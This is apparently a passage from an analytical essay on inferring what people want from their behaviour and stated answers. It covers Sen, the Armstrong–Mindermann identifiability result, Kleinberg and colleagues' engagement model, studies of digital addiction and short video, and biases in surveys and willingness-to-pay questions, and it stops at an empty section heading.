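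### Acting for others, or by a rule

Even when their beliefs are correct, people do not always choose what they expect to be best for themselves. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways that concern for others affects choices. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy. If it does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment.

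Sympathy fits easily into the standard model because the person is still pursuing their own welfare, which other people's fortunes affect. According to Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, commitment fits less well because people act on it when they feel that they ought to, even if this sometimes leaves them much worse off. An economist can count the satisfaction of doing one's duty as part of a person's welfare, but Sen thought this inadequate because people value their commitments for more than that satisfaction. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason that motivates the choice, not in how much welfare the person expects from it.

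If two people each give 50 euros to a campaign against torture, one from sympathy and the other from commitment, their bank statements show the same payment. They might act differently if they could easily stop hearing about torture. The sympathetic donor could relieve their distress by muting the campaign's posts, but the committed donor objects to the torture itself, which muting the posts would not stop.

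People also follow rules. In Sen's best-known example, a guest who would like an apple declines the last one on the table so as not to seem greedy, but would have taken one if there had been two. If both choices are recorded as "an apple or nothing", they violate the weak axiom, although the guest followed the same rule of manners both times. An analyst can repair the record by treating "the last apple" as a separate option, but must know about the manners to know that this is the right repair. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that choices alone cannot show whether a person is consistent. We also need something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

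Politeness also affects what feeds recommend. When someone watches a friend's holiday videos to the end because it would be rude not to, the viewing record is the same as that of someone who loved them.

### How opposite goals produce the same behaviour

In the cases so far, more observation might have helped, because people with different motives would eventually do different things. But *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even an observer who knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out the person's goals without further assumptions.

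Their work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer goals from behaviour. They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The planner, p, is the person's way of turning wants into actions, and it includes all their habits, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

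p(R) = π

The observer knows a person's policy π (how they behave) and wants to find their reward function R (what they want). But for any policy and any reward function, some planner, or rule for turning a reward function into a policy, connects the two. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. For example, a person who finishes every video may do so purely out of habit, whatever they want.

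It is also possible to reverse a person's goals and leave their behaviour unchanged. For any planner p, define a planner −p that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so the reversed planner with the reversed goals produces the original behaviour. Here are three viewers who finish the same video:

| Viewer | Value of finishing | Value of swiping away | Way of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
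| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the action with the higher value |
| Perverse | −1 | 1 | Takes the action with the lower value |
| On autopilot | 0 | 0 | Finishes this video whatever the values are |

Suppose the next video bores the rational viewer, so that finishing it has a value of −1 and swiping away has a value of 1. The perverse viewer's values are again reversed, but this viewer chooses the action with the lower value, so both swipe away. No video can distinguish the two viewers, and neither can asking them questions, because answering is also an action and the theorem covers every action. Rubinstein and Salant's imaginary person, who consistently minimises their own happiness, is a similar case.

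Mistaking one viewer for another can lead to a bad recommendation. Suppose a helper must choose between two feeds for someone whose goals are unknown and who might value either feed at anything from −1 to 1. If the helper picks the first, the person may value it at −1 and the other at 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, in general, no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

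### Why simplicity does not settle it

The perverse viewer seems contrived, and scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the same facts, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding two minus signs turns a program for the rational viewer into one for the perverse viewer. The programs are therefore almost the same length, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

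The shortest explanations are also bad ones. A program that describes a person's planner and goals becomes a program for their behaviour with the addition of a short instruction to apply the planner to the goals. So no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The autopilot explanation is close to that minimum, because it adds only a statement that the person's goals make no difference. Another explanation, about as short, gives every action the person takes a reward of 1 and every other action 0, and has the person pick the action with the highest reward. This implies that nobody ever makes a mistake, so the investor who bought the wrong fund got what she wanted.

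An explanation that we would accept probably has to be longer, because it must specify how far each bias distorts each choice. For instance, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change how much people will pay for something, and a full explanation would have to cover why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture and support it with qualitative evidence. For example, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, which suggests that behaviour can have more than one sensible explanation.

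The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann set such languages aside as unreasonable, although they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Even if such a language were allowed, its simplicity ranking would not be independent evidence for the sensible explanation, because the designer would have had to decide beforehand which explanations of people are sensible.

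Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People judge what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Even a weak assumption, such as that people's choices usually serve their goals better than the worst option would, rules out the perverse viewer.

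Engineers often assume "noisy rationality", under which the chance that a person takes an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, as in the logit model for choice experiments. If finishing a video has a value of 1 and leaving it has a value of 0, the person finishes it about 73 per cent of the time. This assumption allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so someone who falls for the same kind of misleading title every evening will look like someone who loves that kind of video. Such misreadings are common, and more data of the same kind will only increase the probability the system assigns to them.

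### Doing without motives

Some economists and philosophers reply that economics has never needed to know people's motives. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in 2008 that economic models exist to explain choices. On their view, a psychological discovery matters to economics only if it implies that people will choose differently, which economists can test by looking at choices. Whether our viewer felt fear or enjoyment would then be a question for psychologists.

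The difficulty with this reply is that economists also use choices to judge what is good for people. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. In an extreme example from Köszegi and Rabin, a person always chooses cake over a painful death, but it is logically possible that they would be happiest if someone imposed the death on them without offering a choice. No experiment can refute this, because offering the person a choice changes the situation. We reject the idea because we assume that people rank outcomes the same way whether they or somebody else chooses them. That assumption is safe enough in this example. Recommenders rely on it too when they automatically play a video because it resembles ones the person picked, but it is less safe there because part of the pleasure may have come from choosing.

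Philosophers have defended a more careful version of the view, which holds that a preference, in economics, is only a pattern in someone's choices. One attraction is that the same model can then cover both people who deliberate and people who act from habit. Beck replies that economists can cover both without denying that preferences are mental states, by defining a preference as whatever inner process leads a person to choose one option over another and leaving the details to psychologists.

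In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, Thoma (2021) responds to the argument from belief against the pattern view by conceding that economists must say something about the chooser's mind to describe the options. Thoma holds that they can still treat the preference itself as a pattern of choice. As Beck reports the proposal, the description of an option should include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it was present. Beck objects that such a feature changes the choice because the person's motives respond to it. An analyst who has found out which features matter has therefore learned about the person's motives, even if the findings are presented as descriptions of the options.

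Beck's objection is partly right. If the friend's good news leads the viewer to stop watching medical videos, the viewer was probably not watching for fun. But the viewer may have been frightened or checking claims on the friend's behalf, and the good news could end the viewing in either case. Knowing which features affect a choice therefore narrows down the possible motives but doesn't identify the actual one.

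Another objection to the pattern view is that it makes causal explanations circular. Suppose we say that a diner ordered falafel because she prefers vegetarian food. If that preference is only a pattern in her choices, we are saying that she chose falafel because that is what she chooses, which is the circular explanation Samuelson complained of. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection depends on a particular view of explanation. The alternative is, roughly, that a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under a few patterns.

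Beck examines whether a pattern of choice could be a cause, using the common test that one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Suppose a woman picks coffee over tea, and also picks a coin toss that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. If someone had guided her hand to the tea in the first choice, she would still have picked the toss for coffee in the second, because whatever inclines her to coffee would be unchanged. Her first choice did not cause her second, so something else must explain both. A person who wants only a compact summary of many choices can accept this and keep Vredenburgh's view. But a designer who wants to know what will happen if the app stops playing videos automatically needs to know about causes.

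Another defender, Christopher Clarke, stresses that "preference" is a technical term in economics, so it need not work like the everyday word. Beliefs can then be part of the circumstances of a choice. For example, to prefer falafel to kebab is to choose falafel in circumstances that include believing that falafel is vegetarian. Beck, following the philosopher Francesco Guala, replies that this brings back the psychology the approach was supposed to avoid.

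Guala's example of two neighbours shows why it is useful to know the motive behind a choice. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the local Christmas fair, so their records of giving are identical. Tony expects nobody else to give, and regrets that the fair will not take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs. If other people began to contribute, Tony would probably join in and Vince would not. Someone could predict this from Tony's regret, but not from the donation records alone. The example also weakens Gul and Pesendorfer's argument. Later choices can test the prediction, as they say, but the prediction came from evidence other than choices.

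### What forecasts and experiments can do

A forecast can be accurate without identifying the motive as long as conditions stay the same. An observer who has watched Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without important meetings can conclude that she always prefers coffee. That will predict her choice correctly until the first morning of an important meeting. Recommenders keep collecting data, so if our viewer stops opening posts about the illness, the system can learn from the missing clicks, whatever the reason for them. A few days of wrong predictions may not matter to a company that only wants to predict tomorrow's clicks.

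Experiments can go further and rule motives out. To find out how often videos play with nobody watching, engineers could let a video run as usual for 1,000 people chosen at random, and pause it halfway for another 1,000 until they tap the screen. Suppose 600 people in the first group reach the end and 450 in the second. Then about 150 of the 600, a quarter, reached the end only because the video kept playing by itself. If the pause didn't drive away anyone who was watching, those 150 had left the room or stopped paying attention. If it did, the number is smaller. Either way, the experiment cannot identify which of the 600 had stopped watching.

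Additional signals can help engineers infer an individual viewer's motive. Suppose 40 per cent of people who watch a video to check a claim search for the claim afterwards, and only 5 per cent of people who watch for enjoyment do. By Bayes' rule, a search multiplies by eight the odds that the viewer was checking the claim rather than watching for enjoyment. But to obtain these percentages, the engineers need some viewers whose motives they already know. They could ask viewers why they watched, though people can be wrong about their own motives.

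A pattern in several choices can also reveal how someone decides. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who rules out any hotel if another has more stars and a lower price, then picks a favourite from the rest. Suppose the traveller books C when offered hotels A and C, but books A when hotel B is added. No single ranking of the three hotels can explain this, because A and C were available both times. But if the traveller uses the two-step method, B must have ruled out C. Rubinstein and Salant prove that an analyst can recover both the ruling-out rule and the later comparisons from choices of this kind. The analyst must still assume that the traveller uses the method, since another process might produce the same bookings.

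With the right assumptions, we can tell a mistaken belief from a preference. Köszegi and Rabin describe Fiona and Giles, who choose between bets that pay different amounts on heads and tails. Before Fiona has seen any flips, her choices match Giles's. After she sees six heads, her choices change as they would if tails had a 55 per cent chance. If we assume that the coin does not affect how much she values money, we can conclude that she has the same attitude to risk as Giles but falsely believes that tails is more likely after six heads.

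Even when a person has clearly made a mistake, there may be two explanations for it. In another of Köszegi and Rabin's examples, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that now if she could. During labour she asks for it. If she could not imagine the pain beforehand, her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. If she lacked the self-control to carry out a sound plan, her earlier choice is the better guide. Köszegi and Rabin recommend looking for other behaviour on which the two explanations disagree, as economists do with any rival theories. A recommender faces the same problem when someone plans to watch a documentary but spends the evening on feud videos. Without such a test, the viewing log is consistent with both explanations.

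Any such test needs assumptions about how motives affect behaviour. Silva-Leander and Seth (2017), in *Revealed Preferences with Plural Motives*, model people who choose from both self-interested and moral motives, and they also have to start by assuming how these unobservable motives are linked to observable choices. Experiments can support some of these assumptions. For example, engineers could check whether the pause irritates people by trying a shorter one. But if two motives make everything in a log equally likely, no analysis of that log can change the odds between them. Even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation also fits someone who has the opposite goals and always chooses whatever least advances those goals. We can exclude that person only by assuming something about how people choose, and no record of their choices can prove that assumption.

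## When more engagement leaves users worse off

Behaviour is easier to interpret if we assume that people choose sometimes on impulse and sometimes on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model on this assumption. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. The host may be right, but the guest may also be hoping, even while eating, that somebody will take the bowl away. In that case, a kind host who goes by the guest's behaviour makes the guest worse off. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine, because people are less likely to eat salad on impulse.

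A platform is in the host's position, except that it can choose from an enormous number of items and test which ones keep people longest. Kleinberg and colleagues ask what happens when a platform's operators want only to benefit users but can observe only how long those users stay.

### Two selves in one session

The model gives each user an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which weighs the visit against other uses of the time. These are two ways of deciding, and the model makes no claim about separate parts of the brain. Four numbers describe a session:

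- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

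The session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to continue. It loses interest with probability 1 − q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self is done, but the user keeps watching until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average. They bring no value and cost W each. Adding the phases gives

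expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away, so engagement and benefit are both zero.

Suppose a person watches celebrity feud videos with v = 2 and W = 1. The first three feeds below differ only in p, and the fourth has a higher q.

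| Feed | q | p | Expected length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

In feeds A, B and C, the person wants five videos on average, which are worth 10 in total. Every video they watch, wanted or not, takes time worth 1. A session of nine videos has a net benefit of 1, and a session of ten has none. If p rises above 5/6, the person stops opening the app.

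### What the platform can see

Suppose engineers test two changes to feed A. One brings in videos with better cliffhangers, producing feed B. The other brings in videos on a subject that holds the person's interest for longer, producing feed D. Both raise the average session from five videos to nine, so they score equally on a test based on average session length. But the first change reduces the person's benefit from five units to one, while the second raises it to nine.

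An analyst with the length of every session could tell B from D, because session lengths vary more in D, but this method does not work for every pair of feeds. Swapping the values of p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, because the two are interchangeable in the formula for length. If v is 4 and W is 1, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives an average session of six items and a benefit of 14. Swapping p and q gives the same distribution of session lengths but reduces the benefit to 2.

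Suppose the engineers keep raising p. The average session grows from five videos to nine and then to ten, and each change looks like an improvement until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit, because as long as any benefit remains, the platform can lengthen the session by raising p. They suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

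Users would not all leave at once, because their time differs in value. With v = 2 and q = 0.8, someone whose time is worth 1.25 per video leaves the platform when the expected session exceeds eight videos, while someone whose time is worth 0.8 stays until it exceeds twelve and a half. Engineers who look only at session length will see it rise and miss that the people whose time is worth most are leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore advise platforms to track how many people come and how often, as well as how long they stay.

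They also suggest inserting breaks. Someone who still wants to watch will carry on after a break, but someone who was continuing on impulse gets a chance to leave. Many departures straight after breaks are therefore a sign of high p. Similarly, if automatic playback increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Both inferences rest on an assumption about how breaks or automatic playback affect people, and the data alone cannot establish it. Platforms can also ask users whether a session was worth the time.

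Users who understand how the platform learns can try to correct it themselves, but doing so is a burden. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who opens a music app at work to hear calm music, but who lets another artist's songs play longer once they start. To steer the app back to calm music, this person has to deliberately engage with that artist less often.

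### When engagement and benefit rise together

Feed D shows that longer sessions can mean happier users. Content that appeals to the impulsive self is often more enjoyable on reflection too, so session length and happiness can also rise together at first, before happiness falls as sessions keep getting longer. Suppose v = 2 + p, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| p | v | Expected length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
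| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 14 | 0.5 |

The user benefits most when p is about 0.55 and quits when p passes about 0.905. As p rises between those values, sessions get longer but the user benefits less. Session lengths don't show where the benefit starts to fall.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for the user, then it has either a higher p than the best feed or a higher q and a lower v. The second case can occur even when the user doesn't act on impulse. Suppose someone wants to learn to fix a dripping tap, and each video takes time worth 1 to them. Five good videos worth 2 each would bring a net benefit of 5. A padded series that covers the same repair in ten videos worth 1.2 each would bring a net benefit of only 2, but the session would be twice as long.

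By the same reasoning, engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if p is never above 0.05, every item's value is within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed has an average session of five items, the theorem implies that choosing the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user at most about 0.6 worse off. On a poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of calculus tutorials, where the most viewed tutorial may well be the best.

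Ranking by behaviour can also help people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalised rankings with a bestseller list that was the same for everyone. Personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay, although some people gained much more than others.

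### Films that people meant to watch

The model matters in practice only if people's plans and impulses often differ. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for such differences at Quickflix, an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three films at home for as long as they liked. They listed the films they wanted in advance but decided on the night which of the three to watch. If people plan to watch serious films more often than they feel like watching them, they should keep documentaries longer than action films.

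The researchers had 145 American volunteers rate films as "shoulds", which mainly offer long-term benefits, and "wants", which mainly offer immediate ones. They used ratings of 500 films in the Quickflix catalogue to predict scores for all 17,258. They then examined 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006. The same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, a difference of 17 per cent. Those films are near opposite ends of the scale, and for a typical difference between films (one standard deviation), the gap was only about 2 per cent.

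Milkman and colleagues also looked at nearly 12,000 pairs of films that customers had ordered one after the other. Customers returned the pair in reverse order 13.3 per cent of the time when the first film was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3 per cent of the time when it was more of a "want".

A customer might sensibly keep a serious film at home for the rare evening when it suits their mood. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because customers who had rented more films showed less of the delay, as if they were learning not to procrastinate. They also surveyed 121 people who had returned such a pair out of order. About 64 per cent said the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, and 31 per cent said they were saving the other for the right mood. These answers don't settle whether people were procrastinating, since the more appealing film may have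 been the right one for that evening. The records show that people's rankings changed between ordering and watching, but not which ranking served them better.

Later writers have sometimes claimed more than the study supports. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, cites it for the claim that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films but stream the lowbrow ones that Netflix's algorithm recommends. The study covered DVDs from a different company, and the differences it found were small.

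### Limits that people set for themselves

An experiment on phone use gives stronger evidence, because it let people act on their plans. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and people usually could not override it immediately.

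Nobody had to use the tool, but 78 per cent of the group set limits that constrained them and kept those limits until the end of the experiment. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. A person who always does what they planned has no reason to pay for fewer options, so this willingness to pay is evidence of a conflict between plans and impulses.

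The researchers also offered a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues conclude that use is habit-forming, meaning that using an app today makes a person use it more tomorrow. They estimate that without self-control problems, participants would have used the apps for 48 minutes a day (31 per cent) less. That reduction is more than twice the effect of the limits, because in their model lower use also weakens the habit.

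The 31 per cent estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how people respond to incentives. The participants were volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. Other research has found that people sometimes accept such restrictions to please the experimenters, or without much thought. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for months, and that those who used the limits most reported the most trouble with self-control.

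Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users correctly forecast what a visit will bring them. In this experiment, people without the limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent, so they were nearly right, at least about time. Someone who badly underestimated p could keep opening the app even though it left them worse off, and no sudden departure would alert the platform.

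The effect of self-control problems also varies widely between people. In a follow-up brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that these problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They estimate that this overuse costs about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. If these figures are roughly right, most users are closer to feed A or B than to feed C, because overuse reduces what they gain but does not cancel it.

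A time limit is less helpful to someone who stays on an app because their friends are there. Bursztyn and colleagues found that social media benefits users when you consider each one alone, but that its total effect is negative once you include the costs to non-users. Some people would prefer that the platform did not exist but stay on it to avoid missing out. Their heavy use can leave them worse off than if everyone left, even though they have no trouble with self-control.

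### Why one more minute is hard to refuse

Bao (2025), an economist at Princeton, inferred how much viewers planned to watch from what they paid. *Just One More Clip* examines an American drama series with 80 one-minute episodes, which viewers unlock with tokens. According to slides Bao presented in May 2026, the smallest token pack costs $4.99 and unlocks about eight episodes, at 62 cents each, while the largest costs $29.99 and unlocks the whole series, at about 37 cents an episode. Someone who plans to watch everything should buy the largest pack, so buying a small one suggests that they plan to watch only a little. By this measure, paying viewers planned to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51.

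Bao argues that short episodes make the problem worse. Suppose each minute of a drama is worth 2 cents less to a viewer than the alternative, but temptation makes each of the next three minutes seem worth 5 cents more than it is. A one-minute episode then seems worth 3 cents more than the alternative, so the viewer watches it. When it ends, the next episode also seems worth 3 cents more, and so on through the series. A twelve-minute episode seems worth −24 + 15 = −9 cents, so the viewer never starts it.

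A careful viewer might also buy a small pack to find out whether the series is any good. To test this explanation, Bao calculated how viewers' spending would have changed if they had replaced their first $4.99 pack at each stage of the series with a $9.99 one. Before episode 40, the larger pack would have cost them more on average, so the small one was a reasonable choice. Between episodes 40 and 70, when they already knew the series well, the larger pack would have saved them money. This is good evidence of a mistake, but it comes from only 254 observations. The estimate of how long temptation lasts has also changed, from 6.6 minutes in 2025 to 11.2 minutes in the abstract reprinted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026).

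An experiment on another short-video platform shows how hard it is to interpret extra viewing. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people watching between 1 and 5 a.m. to go to bed. The platform ranked these videos higher for a random group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

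Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos and learned from their reaction to the campaign. They describe this as discovering "latent demand" and correcting an error about people's preferences. That is a revealed-preference interpretation, but the increase in viewing is equally consistent with a higher p. The celebrity videos may have given people more of what they wanted, or may have made it harder for them to go to sleep.

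### Whether the reflective self is the real one

Kleinberg and colleagues measure benefit by the reflective self's preferences, which they treat as the person's "actual" preferences. They present this as a choice of perspective. The formula also assumes that every item after the reflective self is done has no value. If those extra items are instead worth 0.5 each, the benefit of feed B is 3 rather than 1. If they are worth 1 each, as much as the alternative, the benefit of feed B is 5, the same as that of feed A. Records of session length don't show how much the extra items are worth.

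Plans can also be wrong. Morewedge and colleagues describe people who value learning about the economy but feel after work that they can only handle sports news. Someone who makes a reading list on Sunday morning may forget how tired they will be on Tuesday night, just as the woman in Köszegi and Rabin's example may not have been able to imagine the pain of labour. People may also plan the evening they think they ought to want.

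Evidence from people who cut down gives only modest support to the preference, held on reflection, for using the apps less. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people paid to use the apps less reported better concentration and a small rise of 0.09 standard deviations in overall well-being. People with the time limits reported a smaller rise, which could have been due to chance. Neither group reported a clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

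*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Researchers paid some users to turn off personalised recommendations for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Those who turned off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards and reported working or studying more efficiently. Those who stopped using the app reported worse mental health and later returned to their usual use. They evidently benefited from the app in some way, even if they would have liked to spend less time on it.

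A waiting period lets people change a limit that was too strict, but not immediately. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants limits that they could extend after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. Someone who still wants more time after twenty minutes is less likely to be acting on a passing temptation, so that choice is better evidence of what they want than either the original limit or an immediate override.

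### Mistake or profit

A simpler explanation for feeds that users regret is that companies earn more when people stay longer. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that profit may be a large part of the problem, but they assume a well-meaning platform to show that the problem would remain without the profit motive. Morewedge and colleagues add that algorithms from non-profit organisations and governments also fail to serve people well. Neither argument shows how much of the harm on commercial platforms comes from honest mistakes.

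In the model, a company that earns money for every video and a company that sincerely believes long sessions show that users benefit would both choose feed C. We therefore cannot infer a company's motive from its feed, just as we cannot infer a viewer's motive from the fact that they finished a video. If both companies learned how little their users were gaining, only the well-meaning one would go back to feed A and accept sessions half as long.

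Bao estimates that removing the $4.99 pack would turn an average loss of 25 cents per user into a gain of 21 cents, but would cut the platform's profit per user from $5.32 to $4.01. A compulsory five-minute break before each token purchase would leave the average user 18 cents better off and cost the platform 71 cents. A company that knew these figures would have a financial reason to leave things as they are, though that does not prove that any company has done so.

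In March 2026 jurors in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. The case was the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. The brief by Allcott and colleagues also describes the decision as a finding that the companies deliberately designed addictive platforms. That is a different claim, because a company can be negligent if it never checked whether long sessions were good for people, like the mistaken platform in the model. To show that a company knowingly put profit ahead of its users' benefit, we would need evidence of what its staff knew and what they did once they knew it.

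## What stated preferences measure and where they mislead

A company that cannot tell from session lengths whether its users are better off can ask them. After an evening of celebrity feud videos, the app might show the question "Was this time well spent?" with a scale from 1 to 5. If the viewer taps 4, the app logs that answer, just as it logged the finished videos, and an analyst still has to infer from it what the viewer thinks.

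### From question to answer

The psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided answering a survey question into four steps, and errors can enter at each one. The person interprets the question, recalls what is relevant, forms a judgement and decides what to report.

Our viewer must first decide whether "this time" means the last video, the evening or the whole week. Even the numbers on a scale affect how people read it. In 1991 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how successful they had been in life, using eleven points from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34 per cent chose the midpoint or lower. When they ran from −5 to 5, only 13 per cent did. People apparently took a low positive number to mean a lack of success and a negative number to mean failure.

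The viewer then has to remember the evening. People are poor at recalling how long they spend on their devices. A 2021 meta-analysis by Douglas Parry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the use people reported and the use their devices logged. Memory can also distort how good or bad an experience was. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. About two-thirds said they would rather repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. If memories of a feed work the same way, a survey at the end of a session may mostly measure how the session ended.

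To judge the evening, the viewer has to compare it with something. It may have been better than doing the ironing but worse than going to bed. The question doesn't specify an alternative, so two people who feel the same about the videos can compare them with different things and give different answers.

Finally, the viewer may tap 4 to get rid of the survey, or 2 because they think they ought to regret watching four hours of feuds. People are more candid when they aren't answering to an interviewer. When Frauke Kreuter and colleagues surveyed university graduates whose records they could check, the graduates were more willing to admit to poor marks on a website than to a human interviewer.

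### What people say they would pay

Economists can check some stated preferences by making people pay. In one common method, a person names the most they would pay for a mug, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If it is no higher than the amount they named, they must buy the mug at that price. Someone who values the mug at 8 euros does best to say 8, because if they say 12 they may have to buy it for 10, and if they say 5 they may miss the chance to buy it for 6. The researcher can also ask the same question without selling any mugs. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real.

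*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35, so people typically overstated what they would pay by about a third. The mean was 2.60 because a few studies found very large gaps, including one ratio of 25. Kanya (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons and found an average ratio of 3.2, with a range from 0.7 to 11.8. The bias is smaller for consumer goods alone. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 115 results and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average.

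A recommender mainly needs to know how options rank. If everyone overstated every price by 21 per cent, the ranking would not change. But the bias varies with the subject. Haghani and Bliemer (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, report that it is often negligible in experiments about health and substantial in those about transport and consumer goods. Murphy and colleagues found that it also grows with the amount. By their estimates, an answer of $10 needs almost no correction, while an answer of $32.50 is about twice what the person would really pay.

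These differences can change a ranking. In one scenario that Schmidt and Bijmolt calculate, people asked directly what they would pay overstate it by 9 per cent for convenience goods and by 28 per cent for specialty goods, which buyers make a special effort to find. Suppose someone says they would pay 12 euros for a specialty product and 10.50 for a convenience one. Dividing by 1.28 and 1.09 gives about 9.40 and 9.60, so the convenience product now ranks higher. The percentages are averages over many people, so they are not suitable for correcting one person's answers.

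Researchers disagree about which questions reduce the bias. Many marketing scholars expected choice experiments to do better than direct questions, because choosing between products resembles shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt instead found that the bias was about ten percentage points larger with indirect methods, such as choice experiments, than with direct questions. Murphy and colleagues, whose data included public goods such as environmental projects, found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a figure.

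### When the answer makes a difference

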